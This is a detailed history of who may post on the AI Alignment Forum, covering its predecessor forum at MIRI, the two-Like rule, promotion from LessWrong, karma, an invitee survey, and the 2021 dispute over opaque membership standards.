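# Who may post on the AI Alignment Forum: membership, promotion from LessWrong and the disputes over access, 2018 to 2026

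## LessWrong and the earlier research forum, 2015 to 2018

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Anyone can read it, but only invited members can post without review. The team that runs the site put the number of members at about 50 to 100 in a 2021 guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Outsiders have disputed how the administrators pick members and whether such a small group is good for the field. They did so most openly in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), which describes a refusal after "a long and opaque process".

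The Alignment Forum shares its database with LessWrong, a much larger public discussion site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with his posts from an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Its main subject was human rationality. Lightcone Infrastructure built the version of LessWrong that went live in 2017 and later built the Alignment Forum, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

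Anyone with an account can write on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also accumulate karma from the votes on what they write. The administrators ask people to vote up what they want to see more of and vote down what they want to see less of. Votes from users with more karma count for more. On the current scale, as set out by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers, an ordinary upvote adds one point if it comes from a new account and two if it comes from a user with 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, worth 1 point at zero karma, 6 points at 1,000 and 10 points at 25,000, up to a maximum of 16. A strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma can therefore cancel ordinary downvotes from ten newcomers. A contributor to the page *Vote strength* recalled that weighted voting was partly meant to stop waves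 of new users from swamping the site and its culture. This is one person's memory, but it fits the design. The research forums that grew out of LessWrong restricted who could write on them at all.

Alignment researchers were already on LessWrong because much of their early work had appeared there, especially their work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. But Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, wrote in *Welcome!* (2014) that research on "Friendly AI", the older name for much of this work, had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. In the discussion under *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), one explanation for the separate site was that academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

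### From an email group to a public forum

Some of the most specialised discussion had meanwhile moved to a closed email group on decision theory. A participant posted a sample of the group's work on LessWrong, a puzzle by Gary Drescher called "agent simulates predictor". A predictor puts a large prize in one box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, which holds $1,000, untouched. An agent with enough computing power can simulate the predictor to learn what it will predict. The agent then treats the contents of the first box as settled and takes both boxes. But the predictor can foresee this and leaves the first box empty, so the agent gets only the $1,000, while an agent with less computing power may do better.

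The participant ended by asking LessWrong's readers whether the site could produce the insights that problems like this needed, or whether the group should carry on as a small clique. One reader wanted the work done in the open. This reader conceded that the average standard of discussion would drop, but expected more good contributions and thought votes would bring the clear thinking to the top. The reader also said the clique was barely active and could go weeks without an email. Another reader favoured posting results on LessWrong and keeping the email list for arcane ideas that new recruits would not follow. That reader was willing to open the list's archives to everyone, but not its subscriptions, because an email list had no voting to protect it.

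MIRI's forum came close to this last suggestion. Fallenstein opened it in late 2014, before it had a name, with help from Elliott Jin, and credited Vladimir Slepnev with the initial impetus. Everyone could read it, but only invited people could write on it. *Welcome!* also gives a practical motive. MIRI had not written up some of its results because a stand-alone report would need pages of context to explain why they mattered. Readers who already shared the background assumptions would not need that context.

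MIRI launched the site publicly on 18 March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. It had been active in private for several months, and the launch notice listed eight articles by six people from that period, including three by Fallenstein. LaVictoire wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many early users came from the closed email group or from LessWrong. LaVictoire explained that MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that new contributors could find and join directly. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director that year, listed the number of posts on the forum among the institute's measures of its own success.

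An early version of the plan allowed only a small group of people with mathematical backgrounds to post. A reader objected that MathOverflow, the question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, was probably the most successful forum of its kind, and that anyone departing from its example should know exactly why. MathOverflow lets newcomers post immediately and gives them more privileges as other users vote for their contributions. MIRI's side replied that their forum had a different purpose. By the public launch, however, the administrators had taken advice from two of MathOverflow's founders, David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, and had adopted a broadly similar system of tiered privileges.

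### The two-Like rule

The administrators divided users into members, who could post, comment and "Like" contributions, and non-members, who started with far fewer permissions. When the forum opened, non-members had a way to get in.

1. The newcomer signs up with a Facebook account, a requirement meant to keep out spam, and posts a titled link to a piece of work on another site, such as a personal blog. Only members and the newcomer can see the link.
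2. One member Likes it. Members may now reply, but the public still sees neither the link nor the replies.
3. A second member Likes it. The link becomes visible to everyone.
4. After the newcomer has posted a few links to good work of their own, the administrators send an invitation. The new member can then post and comment directly, and can Like what others submit.

Non-members could post links to the forum, but only members could see a link until it had two Likes. The administrators applied the same threshold to non-members' comments. Suppose a doctoral student posted a link to a blog post proving a small result about corrigibility, the problem of building a machine that does not resist correction. One member might Like it, and another might reply that a step looks wrong but later add a second Like because the idea is worth discussing. The link and the objection would then both become public,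 but visitors could not read the student's answer until it also had two Likes. After two or three more good links, the administrators would invite the student to join, and the student's contributions would no longer need Likes to become public.

Two members could make a piece of work public by Liking it, without asking the administrators. Only the administrators could invite a newcomer to become a member, however many Likes the newcomer had collected. The administrators set no number of links that would earn an invitation, and they hoped to let members recommend people later.

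The rule also had no step for rejecting a link. A link that nobody Liked stayed out of public view, and its author could not tell whether members had read it and thought it poor or had never opened it. Good work could easily go without Likes on a forum for mathematics. A commenter on Fallenstein's first post had already warned people not to lose heart if nobody seemed to respond, since mathematical proposals take a long time to read and digest.

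The administrators described their ideal as "a transparent box where high-quality conversation happens", with a mechanism for carefully letting new people in. Outsiders could not follow the email group's discussions, but they could read the specialists' discussions on the forum, learn what counted as a good argument there and try to produce one. The limits on participation were also deliberate. The administrators thought that a useful site needed serious moderation, and they relied on members as well as themselves to maintain an idea of what a good and relevant contribution looked like.

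### What counted as relevant

The forum defined its subject narrowly. *Welcome, new contributors!* took its list of topics largely from MIRI's research agenda. The list included decision theory, corrigibility, value learning (how a machine could learn what people value) and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out). General advances in machine learning were off topic unless an author applied them directly to one of these problems. The forum also excluded existential risk, effective altruism and human rationality, which was LessWrong's founding subject.

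Commenters on LessWrong criticised the list on the day of the launch. One read it as a ban on artificial intelligence in a forum about artificial intelligence, called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and declined to take part. Another worried that the wording would put off AI researchers who were friendly to safety work. An early draft had also excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. LaVictoire softened this to "non-technical philosophizing" after a reader pointed out that it might rule out the informal work that formal ideas come from.

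The quarrel over wording reflected a disagreement about how to do the research. A researcher working with MIRI defended designing a safe AI on the assumption of unlimited computing power, then asking which practical algorithms could replace the impossible parts. The researcher thought it was hard to say much about the problem on real machines if it was unsolved even with unlimited computing power. The critic replied that real systems look nothing like these idealised models and will probably be a patchwork of special-purpose techniques, so a proof about the ideal case may not apply to anything people build. The critic also argued that theory and practice usually advance together, and that MIRI could start with something like the recommendation engines that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics. The researcher cited Alan Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose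 computers existed. Others in the thread countered with Charles Babbage, who had designed such a machine about a century earlier with practical uses in mind.

Neither side persuaded the other, but they disagreed less about what the forum should accept than their first exchanges suggested. The researcher said the forum would welcome posts arguing that deep learning can or cannot learn human values, and small-scale demonstrations of value learning of the kind the critic had proposed, but not reports on how well deep learning does on standard tasks.

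The choice of topics directly affected access, because the people who decided what was relevant also gave out the Likes. Most of them had come from the same email group or the same part of LessWrong. Someone with a strong result in another style of safety research might have met every formal condition and still struggled to find two members who cared about it.

### Why the forum gave way to a new one

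By 2018 the scope of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum had become one of the reasons for replacing it. The LessWrong team and the people behind the forum had spent several months discussing whether to build a successor on LessWrong's software. Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, dates the announcement of the successor's beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. The developers gave three reasons for the change when they announced the beta.

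The old site was difficult to maintain. In 2014 Fallenstein described its software as minimal and a little rough around the edges, and LaVictoire repeated the description at the public launch. But one mathematician who moved to the new site complained that it was harder to paste in an essay written elsewhere, because the old forum had accepted formulas as plain text and the new editor did not. The developers later added a similar option.

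The developers also said that the old design made it harder to bring in new researchers, but not which features were responsible. The two-Like rule is an obvious candidate, if it was still in force in its original form (the administrators had said from the start that the details would change). Under that rule, newcomers had to publish somewhere else first and wait for members to notice, and their comments were hidden from the public until two members had Liked them. On LessWrong, anyone could comment and get an answer straight away.

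Finally, the forum was named after "agent foundations", a mathematical approach that was only one way of working on alignment. The field of AI had shifted since 2015, and the developers thought it important for researchers with different approaches to be in contact. They wanted a broader site that was still, in their words, "semi-private".

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, made easier entry for newcomers a core goal of the design. He planned to shut down the old forum within weeks. The team worked with MIRI to import all its contents into the new site and forward the old addresses, so that links to the earlier work would not break.

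## The rules at launch and how members were chosen, 2018 to 2020

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer who posts as Raemon, announced the beta in July 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). He called the project "a fairly major experiment" and asked researchers and LessWrong users for feedback. When the team launched the site that October, it kept most of the beta's rules but let many more people promote outsiders' work from LessWrong.

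### Crossposting, promotion and karma

Everything members wrote on the Alignment Forum appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment. Only members could comment on the Alignment Forum itself. Arnold wanted members to have a focused technical discussion that newcomers could still follow and talk about on LessWrong.

This also addressed a complaint from the old forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF). In *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, a researcher wrote that many or even most colleagues had started posting on LessWrong instead, where it was impossible to find the alignment posts without combing through everything else. The Alignment Forum gave such readers a page with only alignment research. The researcher had also hoped that the old forum would eventually attract the whole field, not just the people around MIRI, and thought that moving to LessWrong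 was a step in the opposite direction. The Alignment Forum did less to address this concern.

Work went from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum only if someone promoted it. In the beta, an administrator could tag a LessWrong comment as an Alignment Forum comment if its author was contributing particularly well to a discussion. At the launch, Habryka announced that any member could promote any LessWrong post or comment. In principle, this raised the number of people who could promote work from a handful to between 50 and 100. It also made entry easier for newcomers, who now needed one member's approval instead of the two Likes required on the old forum.

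Authors kept ownership of promoted work and could reply directly to members who commented on it. Co-authors could not, which the team called a bug when one of them complained in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. To join a discussion under someone else's post, an author had to comment on LessWrong and hope for another promotion.

The two sites also kept separate karma. LessWrong displayed two scores for every user, post and comment: a main score that combined karma from both sites, and a smaller Alignment Forum score, marked with the Greek letter omega. The Alignment Forum displayed only its own score, so a post that was very popular with LessWrong's general readership could look quite ordinary there. Arnold expected the Alignment Forum score to be a better guide to what technical researchers thought of a piece of work.

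The team confirmed in the discussion under the launch announcement that having work promoted did not make a user a member. LessWrong users could log in to the Alignment Forum with their existing accounts, but most would see "not a member" in the corner of the screen. Once a member had promoted any of a non-member's work, that user could earn Alignment Forum karma, and their votes counted towards the scores there. The rights at launch were as follows:

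| | Where they could write | Which scores their votes changed | What else they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader without an account | Nowhere | None | Read both sites |
| LessWrong user | LessWrong | LessWrong only | Apply for membership |
| Author with promoted work | LessWrong, plus replies to comments on the promoted work | Both | Apply for membership |
| Member | Both sites | Both | Promote other people's posts and comments |
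| Administrator | Both sites | Both | Promote work and invite members |

People who were not members of the Alignment Forum could comment on a member's post through LessWrong, where other users could immediately see the comment, vote on it and reply. The comment did not initially appear on the Alignment Forum, but a member who thought it was good could promote it. By 2019, members could promote a comment simply by replying to it on the Alignment Forum, and an administrator guessed that most promoted comments had been promoted because someone wanted to reply to them.

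The comment now appears on both sites. The programmer can answer the members who reply to it, can vote on the Alignment Forum, and starts to collect karma there. But if the programmer comments on a different post the next day, that comment appears only on LessWrong until someone promotes it too. According to Habryka's announcement, if members often promoted someone's work and gave it a significant amount of karma, the system would automatically recommend that person to the moderators as a possible member.

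All of this depended on members reading the comments on LessWrong. During the beta, a user asked whether a reply on LessWrong would reach the Alignment Forum author's inbox, or whether people should expect authors to ignore it. The team had not decided. One developer said that Alignment Forum authors had asked for the LessWrong comments to be easier to find, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to read outsiders' comments.

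### What the first invitees wanted

The team surveyed everyone it had invited to the open beta and got 34 replies. It asked them to imagine a site with one new post a day and to say how often they would want to see each kind of post. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three or four months, 3 once every month or two, 4 once every week or two, and 5 meant a third of all posts.

| Kind of post | Mean score |
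|---|---|
| New theoretical alignment research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning alignment research, typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Good informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal or nearly formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
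| Good informal discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment but likely to interest regulars | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of when and how advanced AI will arrive | 2.2 |

(CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley.)

The small differences in this table mean little because few people answered and the steps on the scale are uneven. But the invitees wanted machine-learning research about as much as theory, and informal discussion of methods almost as much, which supports the team's decision to widen the old forum's scope. Forecasting scored much lower, even though it interests many people who worry about AI.

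The team also asked whether the connection with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean was 3.7, the median was 3, and only one person answered below 3. If all 34 answered this question, at least 17 chose exactly 3 and at most 16 expected to contribute more. Those who expected to contribute more must have averaged about 4.5 or higher to bring the mean to 3.7.

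The connection to LessWrong was therefore unlikely to drive away people who were already interested, and it attracted a good number of them. The survey could not show how many researchers LessWrong would put off, because the team asked only people it had invited, and anyone who disliked the site enough to ignore the invitation had little reason to fill in a questionnaire. Respondents were also only predicting their own behaviour.

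The respondents also predicted that together they would write about one post and 3.2 comments a day. By the summer of 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of that year. That is about two posts and nine comments a day since the launch. These totals don't show whether the 34 respondents predicted their own output correctly, since far more people were writing by then. They suggest that non-members were important to the site, because the team's estimate of the membership had not changed since the launch.

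### Early objections

The bluntest complaint in the beta discussion came from a user who hated that there was "now even more explicit status stratification on LW", with omega marks and votes only for people the moderators had approved. The user asked the team to at least avoid showing ordinary users their "lack of worth".

The user had no interest in writing about technical AI, but liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialised subjects that readers could choose from, such as alignment, the philosophy of consciousness and effective altruism. The user also wanted a way to hide the alignment posts. The first replies were about this kind of filtering. One announced that GreaterWrong now had a separate Alignment Forum view. Another hoped that everyone on LessWrong would one day be able to define their own karma scores, so that the Alignment Forum would simply be the site filtered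 to a particular set of authors.

Neither reply dealt with the marks. The Alignment Forum needed its own karma to rank posts by what researchers thought of them, but the team could have hidden that score on LessWrong without changing who could post or promote.

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 discussion of why researchers did not take part more, one participant raised a more serious form of the objection, arguing that the omega marks, special karma and application process made members look like "the officially approved experts". The participant said that people notice signs of rank even when they try not to, and that this would subtly distort the discussion. After going through the member list, the participant also thought that it represented one school of thought much better than it represented the field.

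Rohin Shah, a CHAI researcher, had called this school "viewpoint X" earlier in the thread. Shah did not define it precisely, but associated it with a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which score each outcome by how much an agent wants it. People with this viewpoint also tended to look for exact solutions, while Shah cared more about methods that still work when something goes slightly wrong. Shah put all of the last 20 or so Alignment Forum posts in this category, except for newsletters and a retrospective.

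Shah's own writing provided more evidence. For the launch, Shah had compiled *Value Learning*, one of three introductory series the team had arranged. Its first two chapters were meant to help people with viewpoint X understand why someone might think that way, and the third gave Shah's actual view. Readers gave the third chapter fewer upvotes than the second and most of the first.

This is one researcher's classification of a small number of posts, and readers could have preferred the earlier chapters for other reasons. But Shah was a prominent contributor and, by that autumn, one of the few people who could promote posts. Shah discussed alignment with people who shared or understood the other view, many of them at CHAI, but said those conversations were not happening on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The team had launched the site as a single online hub for the whole field, so the absence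 of these conversations was a failure by the team's own standard. When asked whether recruiting more researchers with other viewpoints would help, Shah said it would make taking part more attractive personally, but was not sure it was a good idea overall.

### How people got in

At launch, the team said that the Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members, the same figure it gave for the number of people working in the field, and that membership would grow "rarely and slowly". The members were researchers at organisations such as MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, together with their collaborators. Slow growth would have seemed less restrictive to a team that thought it had already invited most of the field.

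After creating an account, people could also apply through a form opened from the top right corner of the site. The team suggested the form for regular LessWrong contributors who wanted to point to their best work, and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields who wanted to take part. The team did not say how good the work had to be or promise an answer.

The team planned to recruit one moderator each from MIRI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and to give them the power to invite members. It thought these moderators would know the field, and the researchers in their own organisations, much better than the site's designers did. The team promised in the launch announcement to add the moderators' names once they were confirmed, but the announcement still doesn't name them.

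The plan seems to have gone ahead only in part. In October 2019, an administrator listed eight people who could promote posts by non-members. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski worked at MIRI, Shah was at CHAI, and Victoria Krakovna was at DeepMind, where Richard Ngo also worked for a time. The others were Habryka, his LessWrong colleague Ben Pace, and a moderator with the username Vaniver. Nobody on the list obviously represented OpenAI, and the people listed could not necessarily invite members. The AI Alignment Forum later had a board with representatives of major research organisations, but its role was to oversee important decisions, not to find new members.

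On 23 June, eight months after the launch, Chris_Leong (2019) asked in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum?* what the administrators were looking for. Applicants could submit papers, blog posts or comments but had almost no idea what standard these had to meet. Chris_Leong did not want fixed criteria and was happy for the moderators to use their judgement, but thought more detail would give people something to work towards.

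According to the answer, the Alignment Forum had been in "something of a transition period", in which nobody was actively attending to promoting posts and comments or adding users. The writer was about to take over the job and was probably Vaniver, whom the administrator named in October as having the final say on promotions. The writer expected to read through a person's comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?", but found it harder to explain what made a comment helpful or insightful. The answer did not mention the automatic recommendations that Habryka had announced.

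A newly approved member then asked for the reason, because other people wanted to know how to get in. An administrator explained that it had come out of a review of old applications before a blog-writing day at MIRI's summer fellows programme, which led to the approval of three or four people. The administrator expected people to become members in one of three ways:

- They could write good comments on LessWrong that somebody then promoted to the Alignment Forum.
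- The administrator could recognise their name from alignment work and think the work was good.
- They could come to an event whose attendees the team thought should get membership.

The writing day was an event of this kind. At the same programme a year earlier, participants wrote so many posts on the day of the beta announcement that LessWrong users complained they could not keep up. Attending a programme run by MIRI was therefore a good way to become known to the administrators, and this route cannot have done much to broaden the membership beyond viewpoint X.

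An outsider who lived far from these events and was not yet known in the field could become a member only through the comment route, which depended on somebody promoting their comments. For an unknown part of the first eight months, no administrator was paying attention to this. Members could still promote comments, but it was nobody's job to look for good ones, so an outsider could write excellent comments throughout this period and get no closer to membership.

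The new administrator did not solve the problem straight away. Habryka started an open thread for the Alignment Forum on 4 October 2019, according to GreaterWrong (2019), and a non-member complained there that promotion seemed haphazard. Somebody had promoted their comparison of decision theories, but not several other posts that they thought were more relevant. They asked for an explanation of the process or more control over it. Failing that, they wanted the team to undo all the promotions, so that their Alignment Forum profile would not mislead visitors about their work.

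In reply, an administrator described a narrower rule than the one Habryka had announced a year before. Any member could still promote a comment, but only the eight people on the list could promote a post. Other members could suggest posts, and Vaniver usually dealt with the suggestions.

The author still could not tell whether a post stayed on LessWrong because every moderator had read it and decided against it, or because they were busy and had never looked past the title. Authors on the old forum had faced the same uncertainty when nobody Liked their links. The administrator thought the moderators had probably missed the posts, and said the team could do better. One person who could promote posts agreed, and admitted doing it "pretty haphazardly" and perhaps never for a post they had not known about before it was published.

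## The 2021 complaint about closed membership

Peter Hase, a doctoral student at UNC Chapel Hill, ran into the same uncertainty in 2020. Hase worked on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally and why they produce their outputs. Hase applied for membership through the website twice that year and heard nothing, although the second application gave more detail about the research.

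In August 2020 Hase had also begun a survey of the field, and Owen Shen of UC San Diego later joined as co-author. Shen was already a member and knew one of the moderators, Ben Pace, so in December Shen messaged him on Hase's behalf. Pace suggested that they post the survey on LessWrong and let the moderators promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it directly on the Alignment Forum. Hase applied a third time, explaining the collaboration, and again got no answer. Shen asked Pace once more in April 2021, a week before the survey's publication. Hase learned only then that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators decided to admit them.

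In *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, Hase and Shen gave their views on several areas of research and listed another 90 papers they had not summarised. Rohin Shah called the survey great and recommended reading it. Hase could not reply to comments because of the bug that affected co-authors, so Shen handled the comments, corrections and updates.

A week or two later, Shen asked whether the survey had changed anything. A moderator said the team would not make Hase a member, and that Hase's posts would do just as well on LessWrong. It turned out that nobody was responsible for admitting members. The moderator did not want to decide alone, would be too busy to pursue the matter for a few weeks, and suggested asking someone else.

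Peter Hase published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* on 4 June 2021, objecting that applicants needed a personal connection to get any response and that it had taken about six months to find out how people became members. Hase also argued that closing the forum harmed its discussions and the field's reputation, and that LessWrong was a strange and risky route to membership. Habryka replied for the team (LessWrong, *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*).

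### The unanswered applications

Habryka apologised and said that the team did not reply to applications. It kept them until it next sent out invitations, so he thought "information submission" might be a better name. An administrator had approved the 2019 batch in this way. On the form, the team warned people that it accepted very few new members and promised only to take their work into account in future decisions. Hase had still expected an answer after pressing "submit" on an application.

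Habryka also thought that Hase and Shen had used the wrong channel. The site had an Intercom chat button in the bottom right corner, and the team usually answered messages there within 24 hours, even at Christmas. Hase had never realised that it was a chat button, and Shen had disabled it years before and forgotten about it. Pace knew about it but had treated Shen's Facebook messages as informal chat among friends. Habryka called this mostly a failure of process by his own team.

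Habryka described Pace as not very involved in the Alignment Forum. But in 2019 an administrator had named Pace as one of eight people who could promote posts, so an outsider could reasonably think he was the right person to ask.

Habryka gave a clearer standard during the exchange, saying that the team basically never invited anyone it did not trust a great deal, or anyone without a long record of good alignment work. Hase did not object to such a high bar, but pointed out that it was stricter and more plainly stated than anything on the form. Hase asked for an acceptance rate or examples of successful candidates, and warned that relying so heavily on trust could make the forum look like "an old boys' club".

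Hase also asked whether the team would accept someone with Hase's own record. Habryka said the team had considered this and decided against it for now. He thought the survey was great, but wanted more highly relevant papers or excellent references. He admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish in ordinary computer science journals more easily than agent foundations researchers could, and much of their work had therefore appeared where he was not looking. He had recently come to think interpretability was more important, and said he might later feel "really silly" for turning Hase down.

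This admission weakens the case for relying on the moderators to recognise good work, because Habryka had not read much of the literature he would have needed to judge Hase. A moderator who knew the interpretability literature might have fixed this, but an acceptance rate would not have.

### What "closed" meant

Hase thought the forum was losing people who would have contributed useful work. Habryka replied that while the team was setting up the site, researchers had told the team almost unanimously that they would not join an open online forum, because discussion on nearly all such forums was so poor. He said restricted membership was almost the whole value of the site for these researchers. They could expect good posts and comments, and could send people links without worrying about what else was on the page.

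He gave no figures. The team could learn from the conversations what would attract established researchers, but not how much good work it would miss by keeping others out. Someone who had helped design the forum conceded that comments on LessWrong were pretty good, so an open Alignment Forum might do well at first. But if the quality later fell, the team would have to start excluding people, which is much harder than letting more people in.

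Hase was not asking for a forum without standards. The two sides were using "closed" differently, as Hase pointed out in the next reply. Hase meant that an arbitrary person on the internet had no way to become a member, since nobody was processing applications. Habryka meant that work had to meet a high standard before it appeared on the site. Shah suggested dropping the word altogether and asking separately who could read the forum and who could write on it. Together with Hase's complaint about membership, this gives three separate kinds of access:

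| | Alignment Forum in June 2021 | Academic journals and conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open to everyone | Often free in computer science, less so elsewhere |
| Writing | Members post directly; others post on LessWrong and need someone to promote their work | Anyone can submit; reviewers decide |
| Joining the people who decide | By the administrators' invitation | By selection as an editor, reviewer or committee member |

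Habryka's strongest evidence was that the Alignment Forum had let the public read far more of the field's discussion, and Hase agreed that it had. But Hase cared most about being able to post and comment directly where the discussion was happening without first getting someone's approval, which public reading access did not provide.

Hase eventually suggested treating the question as a matter of preference. Some people would be content to write on LessWrong and wait for promotion, while others would want direct access. Neither Hase nor anyone else in the thread knew how many people were in each group, or whose preferences should count most.

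### A journal or a conversation

Hase worried about how other AI researchers would react if they discovered the restriction. Many already regarded concern about the long-term risks of AI as a fringe belief. According to Hase, candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks because they knew raising it would lose them an offer, except perhaps at Berkeley. A forum that seemed closed to industry, universities and independent researchers would make the field look even less serious.

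Habryka was not very worried, because most academic discussion also takes place in closed venues. Anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer, whereas responding to a published paper was close to impossible. Conferences made discussion easier, but for someone outside academia, getting to one was much harder than opening a LessWrong account. He also thought it was easier to submit work to the Alignment Forum than to a journal.

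Hase disagreed, having found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it with researchers there than to get the survey onto the Alignment Forum. In principle, anyone could have a paper accepted, attend the conference and join the discussion.

Shah agreed with Habryka on the substance but thought academics would not, because they would compare the site with journals and conferences, which accept submissions from anyone. He offered two replies on the team's behalf. The site could be more like researchers' conversations at a conference, which are usually private. And although conference reviewers may not know who wrote a paper, its authors still have to follow customs that only insiders know and that often have little to do with quality.

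Shah didn't think either reply would persuade an outsider. People who rarely read the Alignment Forum would not know it was meant to resemble a private conversation, and most academics did not accept the criticism of conferences. The comparison with conversation also did not fit Hase's case, because the survey was very close to a review article that a journal could have published.

Habryka's comparison with journals depended on counting a LessWrong post, perhaps followed by a message to an administrator, as a submission. Shah had not thought of it that way before reading the thread, because nobody seemed to be making considered decisions about which LessWrong posts to promote. Shah was one of the eight people who could promote posts in 2019, so a visiting academic would have been even less likely to realize that a LessWrong post counted as a submission.

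Other regular users were also surprised. One had used the forum for a while without knowing that anyone regularly promoted comments from LessWrong. This user expected academics to follow a link to the Alignment Forum, try to comment and find that they couldn't. The user thought it would not occur to them to comment on LessWrong instead, and that doing so might not feel like taking part in a real academic discussion.

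The site's design made this worse. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the forum, had noticed that visitors who were not logged in could see a comment box with a submit button. Habryka tried it and found that pressing the button brought up a login prompt. If visitors then logged in with a non-member's account, the box disappeared and they had no obvious way to recover what they had written. Habryka called this a terrible experience and promised to fix it. Byrnes had been planning to end some posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy, but he thought he would have to disguise the link because the site automatically turned LessWrong links into Alignment Forum ones.

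One participant could not understand the confusion. They said the AI Alignment Forum explained the arrangement in its FAQ, the only post it always kept pinned to the front page, and that people who did not read it had themselves to blame. A member replied that they had read many posts on the site without ever noticing the FAQ. Someone who designed interfaces added that people often don't know they have misunderstood something, so they have no reason to look for a manual.

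Another participant suggested a notice under each post telling non-members that they could comment on LessWrong. This would have solved much of the problem with little effort, but it would also have made the connection with LessWrong more obvious to visitors, and Hase objected to that connection too.

### Entry through LessWrong

Hase had many academic followers on Twitter who would see LessWrong as a site about rationality, and did not want the survey to appear only there. Hase imagined telling a colleague about a great forum for AI safety, then having to admit that contributing meant posting on a different site and hoping for promotion, and having to explain what rationality was.

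Hase also saw a risk that AI safety could become politicised, as climate change has, if people came to associate it with one side of a cultural dispute, but was unsure how likely this was. LessWrong prominently displayed essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger whom Hase liked but who had become a controversial public figure after coverage in the *New York Times*.

Habryka accepted this concern more readily than the others. The team had discussed it with people at length before the launch and decided that the benefits of the connection to LessWrong outweighed the drawbacks. It is hard to get people to check several sites regularly, and many of the researchers the team most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed because they could not keep enough people, and he thought a separate Alignment Forum would have failed too. The old forum had lost writers to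 LessWrong, which supports his view.

Hase thought this plausibly explained how the site had started, but asked whether it still held in 2021. Hase suggested that the Alignment Forum could have separate channels for members and newcomers, so that members could find new work without visiting LessWrong. If the team needed LessWrong's larger readership to help sort submissions, it could admit more members instead.

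Habryka still feared losing too many participants if the sites separated completely, and he thought LessWrong's culture was good for alignment research despite its flaws. But he said the biggest obstacle was probably his team's limited capacity. Sharing code and data greatly reduced the work of running the two sites, and he was already struggling to hire and manage people. He wanted a small team dedicated to the Alignment Forum and said a different relationship with LessWrong would become much more realistic once he had one.

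### Curators and authors

The team defended its high bar for membership mainly by arguing that members were more like curators than authors. Habryka said that every member could promote other people's work. Most people with posts on the forum were not members. Habryka compared membership to serving on a conference committee or editing a journal, roles he thought were more opaque and harder to get than anything on the Alignment Forum.

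Hase called this "a huge shift in concepts" and asked the team to explain it on the website. Someone applying to answer comments on a paper would not expect to need an editor's qualifications.

A member then asked whether much curation happened. The member had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post, and sometimes used a button to suggest a post when unsure. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promoting and most did very little. He still thought the bar should be high, because any member could promote a great deal.

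That is a reason to be careful about who can promote work, but it doesn't justify letting only those people post and comment directly. The team could have let someone like Hase write on the site without being able to promote anything. It had already partly separated these powers in 2019, when most members could post but could not promote other people's posts. Habryka described members' powers more broadly in 2021, so either the rule had changed or administrators understood it differently.

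The person who had helped design the forum was franker, saying that it was hard to know who was suitable, so the standards had to be very high, which made them opaque "by necessity". The designers had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. They hoped that non-members would feel comfortable posting on LessWrong and that members would promote the best of those posts to the forum. The designer said this was obviously not working very well.

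The plan depended on outsiders knowing about the LessWrong route and trusting it. Hase had not heard of the route until Shen contacted a moderator, and then saw little value in it. After reading more of the thread, the designer was fairly convinced that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but did not know how to do this without creating too much work or losing what the restrictions protected.

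### Trials, queues and reasons

Hase had suggested trial periods, which would keep standards high while still giving people a way to join. Habryka said the team had considered them before the launch, but almost everyone it consulted expected people to be disappointed or angry if a trial ended without membership, even if the team had warned them not to expect it. He had felt this himself during internships that were unlikely to lead to a job, because by the end he had invested so much that he was frustrated with the organisation anyway. He also said that trials would take more moderation than the team could manage, and that anyone who failed would be completely shut out.

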